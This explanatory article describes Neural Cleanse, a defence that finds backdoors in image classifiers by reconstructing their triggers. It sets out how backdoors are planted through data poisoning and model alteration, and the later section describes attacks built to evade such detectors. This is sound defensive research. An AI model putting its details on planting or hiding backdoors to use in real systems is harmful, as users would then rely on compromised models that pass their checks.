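# Neural Cleanse: Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks by Reconstructing Their Triggers

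## What is a backdoor in a neural network, and how did defenders look for one before 2019?

Neural Cleanse is a method for finding and removing backdoors in image classifiers, the neural networks that sort pictures into categories. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has hidden in a trained network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Bolun Wang and six co-authors from the University of Chicago, UC Santa Barbara and Virginia Tech presented the method in May 2019. For each category, it searches for the smallest change that makes the network put every image into that category, and it treats an unusually small change as a sign of a backdoor. Earlier defenders had mostly examined the training data or tried to clean a network they already assumed was compromised.

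### How an image classifier works

A neural network that classifies images is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes an image, written as a list of pixel values, and outputs a probability for each category, or label. The label with the highest probability is the network's prediction. A network for handwritten digits has ten labels, and a face recogniser has one for each person it is trained to identify.

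Between input and output lie layers of simple units called neurons. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the computation in layer $i$ as

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_{i-1}$ contains the activations (outputs) of the previous layer, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the adjustable weights and biases, and $\phi$ is a fixed non-linear function. Each image produces its own pattern of activations as the network computes its answer.

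Training sets the weights. The trainer needs images $x_j$ with known correct labels $z_j$, and a loss function $\ell$ that measures how wrong an answer is. A common choice is cross entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label: a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. The aim is to find the parameters $\Theta$ that make the total loss as small as possible:

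$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_\Theta \sum_j \ell(F_\Theta(x_j), z_j)$$

In practice no one solves this exactly. Instead, the computer calculates the gradient, which is how much a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The same calculation works on pixels. With the weights held fixed, the gradient shows how to change each pixel to make a chosen label more probable. Attackers used this method on neural networks before Neural Cleanse used it for defence.

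### What counts as a backdoor

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues give the example of a face recogniser that labels any face "Bill Gates" when a specific symbol is on or near it. The network classifies photographs without the symbol correctly. The symbol is the trigger, and "Bill Gates" is the target label, which is called infected because a backdoor leads to it. A network trained to label Barack Obama's face as Bill Gates does not have a backdoor by their definition, because it has no trigger that works on other faces. They class that case as ordinary poisoning, meaning the corruption of a model through bad training data.

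The usual way to check a classifier is to measure its accuracy on clean data, meaning correctly labelled images without the trigger. This test misses a backdoor that responds only to the trigger, and nobody can test every possible image. Software has had a similar problem for much longer. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) compares the neural version to malicious code that lets an attacker in with a secret password. An analyst can look for the password check by reading the program, but a neural network is a set of matrices, and no line in them corresponds to that check.

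### How attackers planted backdoors

Training a large network is expensive, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a finished model. Gu and colleagues described how a malicious trainer could exploit this dependence. The trainer controls the whole training process, and the user checks only that the returned network is accurate on images the user has held back. The attacker picks a trigger and a target label, stamps the trigger on copies of some training images, relabels those copies with the target label, and trains the network on the mixture. The network learns both the normal task and the association between the trigger and the target label.

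Their first experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as one of the triggers. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network without the backdoor, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of images with the trigger. In a second variant, the trigger turned every digit into the next one up, which worked on more than 99% of images. The attack succeeded even when images with the trigger made up 10% of the training set.

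Gu and colleagues then tested the attack on American traffic signs, using stickers about the size of a Post-it note as triggers. The network classified over 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. It did the same, with 95% confidence, for a photograph of a stop sign near their office on which they had put a real yellow Post-it. The backdoor also survived partial retraining. After they adapted the network to Swedish signs using only clean images, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

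In the digit and stop-sign experiments with a single target, each backdoor was meant for images of one original class. Wang and colleagues tested a broader version of the attack. They stamped the trigger on randomly chosen training images and gave them all the same target label so that the trigger would work on any image, a property their method depends on.

The attacker in *BadNets* is very powerful. Chen and colleagues studied a much weaker one, such as an insider who can slip a few pictures into a company's training set but knows neither the other pictures nor the network's design. In a face recognition training set of about 600,000 images, around 50 poisoned images were enough to make a pattern such as a pair of glasses work as a trigger, with an attack success rate above 90%. The attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the network assigns to the target label.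 If the attacker only wanted the network to misidentify near-copies of one photograph, five poisoned images were enough. Real glasses worn in front of a camera were less reliable. With sunglasses, 40 poisoned images gave complete success for two of the five people who took part, but even 200 did not for the other three.

The third attack needs no training data at all. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, assume an attacker who downloads a published model, alters it and publishes it again. The conditions for this were good: Liu and colleagues counted over 16,000 downloads of Mozilla's speech recogniser DeepSpeech within two months, and users had no mechanism for validating a shared model. Their method, which later papers call the Trojan Attack, has three steps:

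1. The attacker chooses the shape and place of the trigger, say a small logo, and picks one or a few neurons inside the network that pixels in that area can easily influence. Gradient descent on those pixels then makes the neurons respond as strongly as possible. In one illustration the activation of the chosen neuron rises from 0.1 to 10.
2. The attacker makes substitutes for the missing training images. Starting from an average face, the computer adjusts the pixels until the network is confident that it sees a given person. The result usually looks nothing like that person, but it serves for training.
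3. The attacker retrains the later layers on these substitutes, once without the trigger and with the right label, and once with the trigger and the target label.

The first step distinguishes the attack from *BadNets*, where any sticker can serve as the trigger. An arbitrary logo affects most neurons only weakly, so making the network react to it would require changing so many weights that normal accuracy would suffer. If the trigger already excites a few neurons strongly, the attacker only has to strengthen the link from those neurons to the target label. Liu and colleagues altered five networks this way, for tasks from face recognition to simulated driving, and each took minutes to hours. On average, the altered networks made 2.35% more errors on normal data, and the trigger worked about 97% of the time.

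### Adversarial examples and universal perturbations

Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are better known. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often invisibly, so that an unmodified network misclassifies it. The attacker computes the alteration for that one image, and it generally has no effect on other images. A backdoor trigger works on many images, and it requires someone to have changed the network beforehand. Wang and colleagues use both differences to distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples.

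Universal perturbations blur the first of these differences. A universal perturbation is a single change that makes an unmodified network misclassify many different images, and some work across network designs. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs, including these, as bugs in non-malicious models, whereas a backdoor is planted by an attacker. This distinction depends on the network's history, which a defender who has only the finished network cannot see. If the defender finds a small patch that turns nearly every image into "speed limit", theweakness could have been planted or could have come from ordinary training. Neural Cleanse uses size to distinguish the two, on the expectation that the patch needed to reach a backdoored label will be much smaller than the patch needed for any other label.

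### Defences before Neural Cleanse

One obvious defense is to search the training set for poisoned images. Chen and colleagues tried this against their own attacks. Counting the images per label did not help, because the counts were already very uneven. Removing the 5% of images farthest from the average image caught none of the poisoned ones. They also tried starting from a network already trained on trustworthy face images and retraining only its last layer on the poisoned data. This made some triggers much harder to plant (one faint overlay needed 1,154 poisoned images), but it did not stop the attacks.

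A different group, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), got much further in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* by examining the network's internal activations. A stop sign with a sticker and a genuine speed-limit sign may both be classified as "speed limit", but for different reasons, so their activations in the last hidden layer should differ. Activation Clustering therefore trains a network on the suspect data, records those activations for every training image, and splits the images under each label into two groups by similarity. The algorithm always produces two groups, even when no images are poisoned, so a further test is needed to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspect group and see how it classifies the images left out. The new network mostly classifies poisoned stop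 signs as stop signs, despite their "speed limit" labels.

On MNIST with 10% poisoned data, the method separated poisoned from legitimate images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% when the same grouping was applied to raw pixels. It made no errors on a set of traffic signs or on film reviews in which the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse". *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the two groups no longer separate well when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel in CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. More basically, the defender needs the poisoned training set, which someone who has downloaded a model does not have. A Trojan Attack also leaves the original training data clean, so the method would find nothing there.

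Other defences worked on the network itself. In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) proposed three remedies for the buyer of a ready-made network: screening inputs for anomalies, retraining, and preprocessing inputs to disrupt the trigger. They tested these only on MNIST, and Chen and colleagues, who developed Activation Clustering, pointed out that the remedies required 10,000 to 60,000 trusted images.

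Fine-Pruning, which Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg published in 2018, removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images until accuracy on a trusted test set has fallen to a set limit, then trains the remaining network a little further. This approach fits the observation in *BadNets* that some neurons in the traffic-sign networks became active only when the trigger was present. Fine-Pruning does not determine whether a model had a backdoor. A cautious user could apply it to every downloaded model, but when Wang and colleagues ran it on one of their traffic-sign classifiers, the model's performance dropped rapidly.

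One early idea for detecting a backdoor from the model alone was to check whether its mistakes were concentrated on one label. Liu and colleagues suggested this after noticing that their altered face recogniser's mistakes were concentrated on the target label, while the original's were spread almost evenly. Wang and colleagues found that the check consistently failed on one of their infected traffic-sign models.

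### The problem that Neural Cleanse took on

Wang and colleagues presented their paper on 21 May 2019 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in San Francisco. The programme from IEEE (2019), the engineering association behind the conference, lists six papers in the machine-learning session. Two concerned adversarial examples, among them DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences. The other three dealt with privacy, including how the updates that participants exchange in collaborative learning leak information about their data. Of all the papers listed for the symposium, Neural Cleanse was the only one on backdoors in neural networks. (Another paper with "backdoor" in its title is about authentication tokens.)

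The defender in the paper has the trained network, a set of correctly labelled images and enough computing power to run and modify the network. The defender does not have the attacker's poisoned samples, according to Wang and colleagues' talk slides. The defender also does not know whether the network has a backdoor, which label is the target or what the trigger looks like. Fine-Pruning works with much the same materials but does not determine any of these things, and Wang and colleagues wanted to determine all three before trying to remove the backdoor. They argue that discarding the network is not always an option, because a user may have no other supplier and no training data to train a new one.

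Neural Cleanse makes one assumption about the attacker, that most labels are left uninfected, because planting many backdoors in one network would risk discovery. The paper also explains why its method does not search for more direct traces. A trigger can have any shape and may be only a few pixels in a corner, so scanning incoming images for it is hard. Activations are difficult to interpret, and a rule that picks out suspicious neurons in one network may not work in another. By the paper's definition, every working trigger makes the network assign the target label to images of any class, so a defender can search for a change with that effect without knowing what the attacker's trigger looks like.

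## How does Neural Cleanse find and remove a backdoor, and how well did it do in its authors' tests?

Neural Cleanse runs this search once for every label and compares the sizes of the changes it finds. The comparison rests on the idea that a backdoor is a short cut. Imagine every possible image as a point in a space that the network divides into regions, one per label. In a clean network, a single change that carries all images into the "speed limit" region has to be large, because it must outweigh everything that makes a stop sign or a yield sign look different. A backdoor gives every image a much shorter route to the target label. Wang and colleagues write this as

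$$\delta_{\forall \to t} \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i \ne t} \delta_{\forall \to i}$$

Here $\delta_{\forall \to t}$ is the smallest change that moves every image to the target label $t$, $|T_t|$ is the size of the attacker's trigger, and the right-hand side is the smallest change that does the same for any uninfected label. The first inequality holds because the trigger also moves every image to $t$. The second is an assumption about attackers, who have a reason to keep their triggers small and inconspicuous.

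The group came to this idea after failing to find backdoors in the weights. *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems* (Yao, 2020), a co-author's dissertation, describes an attempt based on gradients. At the end of training, the gradients from the clean and poisoned images should roughly cancel out at each weight. If the defender recomputes the gradients with clean images alone, the weights that matter to the backdoor should have the largest gradients. In an infected digit classifier, most of the weights with the largest gradients led to the target label. In a traffic-sign classifier, they led to various other labels, because that backdoor worked by lowering the network's confidence in the competing labels.

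### Searching for the smallest trigger

The search needs a formula for putting a trigger on an image $x$:

$$x' = (1 - m) \cdot x + m \cdot \Delta$$

The pattern $\Delta$ is an image the same size as $x$ and contains the trigger's colours. The mask $m$ has one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays; where it is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel; and values in between blend the two. A white 4×4-pixel sticker has a mask of 1 on its 16 pixels and 0 everywhere else. Earlier attacks used only masks of 0s and 1s, but intermediate values let gradient descent adjust the mask gradually.

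For a label $y_t$, the computer then looks for the mask and pattern that solve

$$\min_{m, \Delta} \; \ell(y_t, f(x')) + \lambda |m| \quad \text{for } x \in X$$

$X$ is the defender's set of clean images, and $f(x')$ is the network's output for an image with the candidate trigger. The loss $\ell$ is again cross entropy, with $y_t$ in place of the correct label. The trigger's size is $|m|$, the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of the mask's values. The white sticker has a size of 16. The network's weights stay fixed.

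The number $\lambda$ determines how much a large mask counts against a candidate. If it is too high, the search ends with a tiny trigger that fails on many images, and if it is too low, the trigger works but is larger than necessary. The program therefore adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the trigger sends more than 99% of clean images to $y_t$. Wang and colleagues found that detection did not depend much on the exact percentage.

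Neural Cleanse finds a trigger for every label, infected or not, because a large enough patch can make the model assign any label to any image. It can therefore detect a backdoor only by comparing the triggers' sizes.

### Picking out the infected label

To decide whether a trigger is unusually small, Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The program takes the median of all trigger sizes, calculates how far each size lies from it, and takes the median of those distances. The anomaly index of a label with trigger size $s_i$ is

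$$\frac{|s_i - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The constant converts the MAD into a standard deviation. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the mean, so the constant is 1/0.6745, or 1.4826. Neural Cleanse flags a label as infected if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median.

Suppose a network has ten labels with trigger sizes 12, 60, 64, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78, 82 and 90. The median is 71. The distances from it are 59, 11, 7, 3, 1, 1, 4, 7, 11 and 19, and their median is 7. The first label's index is therefore 59 / (7 × 1.4826) = 5.7, far above the threshold. Using the mean and standard deviation instead would give only 2.6, because the very small trigger lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation.

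Suppose the attacker had used a larger trigger, so that the first size is 55 instead of 12. The median and the MAD stay the same, but the index falls to 16 / (7 × 1.4826) = 1.5. The first label still has the smallest trigger of the ten, but the method misses the backdoor because, in this example, it flags only sizes below about 50.

### Detection in six infected networks

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six infected networks. They trained four themselves with the BadNets technique, using as the trigger a white square in the bottom right corner that covered roughly 1% of the image. These four classified handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and two sets of faces (YouTube Face and PubFig). The other two were face recognisers from the creators of the Trojan Attack. Their triggers covered 7% of the image; one was a square and the other a watermark of text and a symbol.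 The attack success rate was at least 97% in all six networks.

| Network | Labels | Size of original trigger | Size of recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 16 | 12.00 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 16 | 14.71 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.79 |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171.11 |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.24 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.24 |

Every infected network had an anomaly index above 3, and every clean counterpart had one below 2. The result was the same when the defender searched with half of the test images instead of the training set. There were no false alarms, but only five clean networks were tested, because the two Trojan networks share one clean original.

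Identifying the target label was harder. In four of the infected networks the method flagged only the target, but it also flagged one uninfected label in Trojan Square and 23 in YouTube Face. Wang and colleagues do not regard this as a practical problem. They argue that the extra labels are more vulnerable than the rest, and removing the supposed backdoors reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The true target also had the smallest trigger in every network, so a defender could have found it by ranking the flagged labels by trigger size.

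The search is slow when there are many labels. For YouTube Face, it took 14.6 seconds per label on one graphics processor, or 5.2 hours in total, and a full search of a Trojan network could take up to 17 days. The list of the 100 labels with the smallest triggers hardly changed after about ten rounds of optimisation, so Wang and colleagues completed the search only for those 100 and for another 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal spread. This cut the time for YouTube Face to 1.3 hours. The anomaly index was almost identical (3.92 instead of 3.91), and the number of wrongly flagged labels fell to nine.

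### What the threshold does not mean

Wang and colleagues convert the index into probabilities in a way the statistics do not support. They state that a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, and in their results they treat an index above 3 as a probability above 99.7% that the network is infected. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) repeats this reading, treating any model above 2 as more than 95% likely to contain a backdoor.

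In a normal distribution, about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean and about 2.3% lie below that range, so the method has about a 2.3% chance of flagging a given uninfected label. The probability that a flagged network has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are. If ten of 1,000 downloaded networks were infected, a test that caught all ten but also flagged 5% of the clean ones would flag about 60 networks, and only about one in six of those would have a backdoor.

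Each additional label also adds a chance of a false alarm. If trigger sizes were normally distributed and independent, a clean network with ten labels would have a 21% chance of at least one flagged label, and one with 43 labels a 63% chance. In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) proposed a different test that lets the defender choose the false-alarm rate. In *UMD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) raise the threshold as the number of values grows, from about 2.6 for ten values to about 3.9 for 1,283. When they set Neural Cleanse to a false-alarm rate of 5%, it flagged 40% of their clean CIFAR10 classifiers.

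Trigger sizes do not exactly follow a normal distribution. They cannot be negative, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution is lopsided. A normal distribution would put about 29 of the 1,283 labels in the clean YouTube Face network below the threshold, but none fell below it.

### How closely the recovered triggers matched

The recovered triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images, as expected, because the search optimises for this. In the four BadNets networks, they appeared in the same corner as the originals and looked roughly like them, with some pixels missing or in the wrong colour. Wang and colleagues say these differences arise because the network may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, and because the search removes pixels the backdoor does not need.

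The triggers recovered from the Trojan networks looked nothing like the originals and were in different places. The one from Trojan Square was also about eleven times smaller than the original. Wang and colleagues think the Trojan Attack also affects neurons it doesn't target, which allows many different patterns to activate the backdoor. The search returns the smallest pattern it can find.

They also compared the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most for the attacker's trigger with the 1% that mattered most for the recovered one. They divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. The ratio was between 0.58 and 0.89 for the BadNets networks, but only 0.10 and 0.12 for the Trojan networks. A recovered trigger can therefore be good evidence of a backdoor without showing which neurons the attacker's trigger uses, and this matters for two of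 the three remedies.

### Three remedies

One remedy is a filter that blocks images while the network is in use. For each image, it averages the activations of the neurons that respond most to the recovered trigger, and blocks the image if this average is too high. With the threshold set to block 5% of clean images, the filter missed less than 1.63% of images with the original trigger in the BadNets networks, and 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan networks.

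Another way to remove the backdoor is to prune the neurons that respond to the recovered trigger by setting their output to zero. In the traffic-sign network, pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero and lowered accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. Pruning was much less effective in an earlier attempt Yao describes, which was similar to Fine-Pruning and didn't use the trigger. After the group had removed 78.1% of the neurons, accuracy had fallen to 60.4%, but the backdoor still worked more than 82.3% of the time.

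The results also depended on which layer was pruned. The second-to-last layer of the YouTube Face network has only 160 neurons, many of which are used for both the backdoor and normal recognition, and pruning there reduced accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer (a layer that detects local patterns) instead brought the attack success rate below 1% in all four BadNets networks and reduced accuracy by less than 0.8%.

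Pruning failed on Trojan Square. Pruning 30% of the neurons reduced the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A real defender could test only with the recovered trigger, and would have concluded that the backdoor was mostly gone.

Unlearning was the most effective remedy. The defender puts the recovered trigger on some clean images, keeps their correct labels, and trains the network a little further, so that it learns to ignore the trigger. Wang and colleagues used 10% of the original training data (all of it for PubFig, which is small), added the trigger to a fifth of those images, and trained for one pass. For comparison, they also retrained the networks on clean images only.

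| Network | Attack success before | After unlearning | After retraining on clean images only | Accuracy before | Accuracy after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.90% | 0.57% | 93.37% | 98.54% | 97.69% |
| GTSRB | 97.40% | 0.14% | 95.69% | 96.51% | 92.91% |
| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 95.10% | 97.50% | 97.90% |
| PubFig | 97.03% | 6.09% | 93.30% | 95.69% | 97.38% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 10.91% | 70.80% | 79.20% |
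| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 71.40% | 78.80% |

Unlearning reduced the success rate of the attacker's original trigger to at most 6.70% in all six networks. The largest loss of accuracy was 3.6 percentage points, in GTSRB. In the BadNets networks, retraining on clean images without the recovered trigger left the backdoor almost intact. In the Trojan networks, the same retraining removed most or all of the backdoor and improved accuracy about as much as unlearning did, so the recovered trigger contributed little.

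### Five harder cases

Wang and colleagues then tried five variations of the attack that might defeat their method.

Neural Cleanse still detected the backdoors in all four BadNets networks when the trigger was more complex, a square of randomly coloured pixels instead of a white square. Unlearning then brought the attack success rate below 4.2%. Triangle and checkerboard triggers in the traffic-sign network gave similar results.

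Large triggers did defeat detection, as the example with a size of 55 illustrates. On traffic signs, which are 32×32 pixels, the method missed white squares larger than 14×14, or about 19% of the image. The limit depends on how large a change the uninfected labels require. That change is larger in YouTube Face, where the method could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image, compared with 18% for MNIST. Wang and colleagues point out that people are more likely to notice a large trigger, but accept that an attacker might find a way to make one inconspicuous.

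Infecting many labels, each with its own trigger, makes the comparison of trigger sizes less reliable. If half of the labels in the invented example had triggers between 12 and 16, the median would drop to 44 and the MAD would rise to 31, giving the smallest trigger an index of only 0.7. On traffic signs, detection became very difficult once more than eight of the 43 labels were infected. The corresponding limits were three of ten labels for MNIST, 24 of 65 for PubFig and 375 of 1,283 for YouTube Face. The search still recovered the correct triggers, so a cautious defender could skip detection and apply unlearning to every label. When all 43 traffic-sign labels were infected, unlearning them all reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

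An attacker can also give one label several triggers. Wang and colleagues used nine white squares in different positions as triggers for the same traffic-sign label. A single run found and removed only one of them, but three rounds of detection and unlearning brought the success rate of all nine below 5%.

The last variation is the source-specific backdoor, whose trigger works only on images from certain classes. The standard search may miss it because it looks for a change that works on all images. Wang and colleagues propose searching separately for each pair of original class and target label. They tested this on one pair of MNIST labels and successfully detected and removed the backdoor. The search time grows with the number of labels. At 14.6 seconds per search, covering every pair in YouTube Face would take about nine months. They suggest that a divide-and-conquer search could greatly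 reduce this time, but leave the detailed evaluation to future work.

The authors note that they tested Neural Cleanse only on images. They expect infected labels to be unusually easy to reach in other kinds of data too, but applying the method there would first require defining what a trigger is and how to measure its size. They also acknowledge that attackers may find countermeasures beyond the five tested in the paper. In his dissertation a year later, Yao added that the threshold of 2 might need recalibrating for other systems.

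## Why do some backdoors escape Neural Cleanse?

Neural Cleanse works best when one small, fixed patch activates the backdoor on images of every class, when few labels are infected, and when the attacker has not prepared for this search. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers built backdoors that violate each of these conditions. Others found that the method can also miss the plain white square triggers it was designed to find.

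### Triggers that are not one small patch

Neural Cleanse searches for triggers made of a mask and a pattern that stay the same for every image. In 2020, Anh Nguyen and Anh Tran presented a backdoor whose trigger changes with the input, so a pattern that works on one image fails on another. The target label therefore need not be any easier to reach with a single mask and pattern than the other labels.

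WaNet, a 2021 attack, slightly warps the whole image instead of adding a pattern to it. Each pixel's new value depends on its neighbours in that image, so a fixed pattern cannot reproduce the warp. A mask would also have to cover most of the image to imitate it.

Other attacks use a faint reflection as the trigger, like the one a window leaves on a photograph. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, point out that people barely notice such a trigger, but its L1 norm is large. Neural Cleanse can therefore fail to flag the network even if its search recovers the reflection correctly.

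Lukas and Kerschbaum also tried to repair a CIFAR10 network with a WaNet backdoor by retraining it with the trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructed. The attack success rate was 29% before the repair and 28% after it. This is a weak test because the attack hardly worked even before the repair.

However, unusual triggers do not always escape a search for a fixed pattern. Lukas and Kerschbaum built a detector that also looks for one constant trigger, but compares the suspect network with a repaired copy of it. They expected warps and reflections to evade it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.65 for WaNet's warps and 0.70 for reflections on CIFAR10. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, the scores were 0.63 and 1.00, respectively. They explain that poisoning makes the network more sensitive to changes in general, so patterns very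 unlike the trigger can also work as triggers.

### Triggers that work only on some images

A source-specific backdoor works only on inputs from certain classes, so it does not create a shortcut from every class to the target label. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* lists Neural Cleanse among the many defences that fail against this type.

Wang and colleagues proposed searching by pairs of classes, which can help, but for the 43 traffic signs this would take 1,806 searches instead of 43.

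Searching by pairs still assumes that all images of a class respond to the trigger in the same way. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) breaks this assumption with a backdoor whose trigger works only if the image also has some harmless feature that occurs across many classes, such as rain on a traffic sign or glasses on a face. For example, a white square on a stop sign activates this horizontal class backdoor only if the image also shows rain.

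In traffic-sign networks, the trigger worked on about 99% of rainy images and only about 1% of the others. Ma and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of two tasks (traffic signs and faces) and two kinds of attacker (one who supplies data and one who controls training). They ran Neural Cleanse 20 times on each network, using test images, some of which had the harmless feature. It missed the backdoor every time. The average anomaly index was between 1.55 and 1.72, and the recovered triggers did not resemble the white square in pattern or position.

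They also tested MOTH, a 2022 defence that uses the Neural Cleanse technique to find triggers between selected pairs of classes, then retrains the network to resist them. After retraining, the attack still succeeded at least 94.7% of the time in the digit networks. In one set of traffic-sign networks, MOTH reduced the attack success rate to zero, but accuracy fell to 47.4%. In the face networks, it roughly halved the success rate and lowered accuracy by 11 to 12 percentage points. A defender could run the search on rainy images alone, but would first have to guess that the backdoor involved rain.

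### Several infected labels

The stress tests in the Neural Cleanse paper had already shown that detection fails when too many labels are infected. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Ni and colleagues (2022) tried a different attack with several targets, hiding faint triggers in the red, green and blue components of CIFAR10 images.

| CIFAR10 network | Infected labels | Highest anomaly index |
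|---|---|---|
| A different target for each colour | 3 of 10 | 1.65 |
| One target, trigger needed in all three colours | 1 of 10 | 0.81 |
| Clean | 0 of 10 | 1.32 |

Neural Cleanse judged all three networks clean, although the attacks on two of them worked on more than 90% of images on average. Only the network with three targets provides evidence about whether the number of infected labels matters, but its triggers were not fixed patches, so either property could have caused the failure. The network with one target had a lower anomaly index than the clean one, so any threshold low enough to flag it would also have flagged the clean network. The paper gives only one index for each kind of network, so it is unclear how much the index varies between training runs.

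Neural Cleanse did flag a network with three targets when Xue and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten categories from TinyImageNet, another set of photographs. It identified the targets as labels 0, 2 and 7, but they were 0, 1 and 2, so an attacker could still have used the backdoor that targeted label 1. The triggers it recovered for the two correct labels looked nothing like the real ones.

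### Attackers who prepare for the detector

Neural Cleanse can detect an ordinary backdoor without finding the attacker's exact trigger, because the backdoor also responds to many rough approximations of it. In *BELT*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023) call these approximations fuzzy triggers and regard them as the weakness that most detectors exploit. Their attack makes a backdoor respond only to close copies of the real trigger. They report that, with almost no loss of attack success, it allowed four older attacks to evade seven defences, including MOTH and ABS, a 2019 detector that stimulates neurons one at a time to see whether any can force a particular label. They also list Neural Cleanse, which depends on approximate triggers too, among the defences a victim might use.

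*On Model Outsourcing Adaptive Attacks to Deep Learning Backdoor Defenses* (2024) provides more direct evidence. The attacker trains a network for a customer and uses the easiest kind of trigger to detect, a small white square. The networks evaded Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD (a classifier that learns from thousands of examples to recognise backdoored networks) at the same time, with an attack success rate above 97%. The attack also evaded two newer detectors, FeatureRE and Beatrix, and won second prize in a 2022 competition on detecting trojans. It stayed within the conditions that the detectors' designers had set, so an unusual trigger cannot explain the result.

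*Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) presents an earlier adaptive attack, but the only part of Neural Cleanse it tests is the pruning remedy, so its results don't show whether the trigger search would have flagged the networks. Tan and Shokri used the attacker's actual trigger for pruning instead of searching for one. Pruning removed an ordinary backdoor from one of their traffic-sign networks but lowered accuracy by about 8%. When they adapted the backdoor to the remedy, pruning removed useful neurons first, and the attack success rate rose as accuracy fell. In two of their four combinations of network and dataset, pruning had already failed against the ordinary backdoor.

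Researchers still use Neural Cleanse to test new attacks. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (November 2026) applied it to vision encoders, pretrained networks that turn images into features and that users adapt to their own tasks. Their backdoor becomes active only after a user trains the published encoder further on clean data. On aerial photographs in 45 categories, the trigger had almost no effect before this training and an attack success rate of 87% after it.

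Neural Cleanse flagged none of ten clean networks, none of five dormant ones and one of five active ones. In that network, the real target was not among the five labels it ranked most suspicious. Neural Cleanse predictably missed the dormant backdoors, because a trigger that does not yet work creates no shortcut. The active networks are a fairer test, but their trigger was a faint pattern over the whole image, and Neural Cleanse also has trouble finding triggers of that kind.

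CLIP-Inspector, a newer form of trigger inversion, did better. It detects backdoors in networks built on CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from images and their captions. It flagged all five CLIP networks that Jin and colleagues had attacked, and its repair reduced the attack success rate to 2.15%. Jin and colleagues had tested Neural Cleanse on a different type of network, so the two results are not directly comparable.

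### Failures without a clever attacker

*Towards A Critical Evaluation* also describes two failures with ordinary triggers and no attempt at evasion. One affects every network with only two labels. Suppose that the trigger sizes are $t_1$ and $t_2$, with $t_1 < t_2$. The median is halfway between them, so both sizes lie $(t_2 - t_1)/2$ from it, and the MAD is the same number. The anomaly index is therefore

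$$\frac{(t_2 - t_1)/2}{1.4826 \times (t_2 - t_1)/2} = \frac{1}{1.4826} \approx 0.67$$

Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger for each label and flags a label whose trigger is unusually small compared with the others. If a network has only two labels, both trigger sizes are equally far from their median, so neither counts as an outlier. Neural Cleanse would therefore pass any network that sorts scans into "tumour" and "no tumour", even if a single pixel could change the diagnosis.

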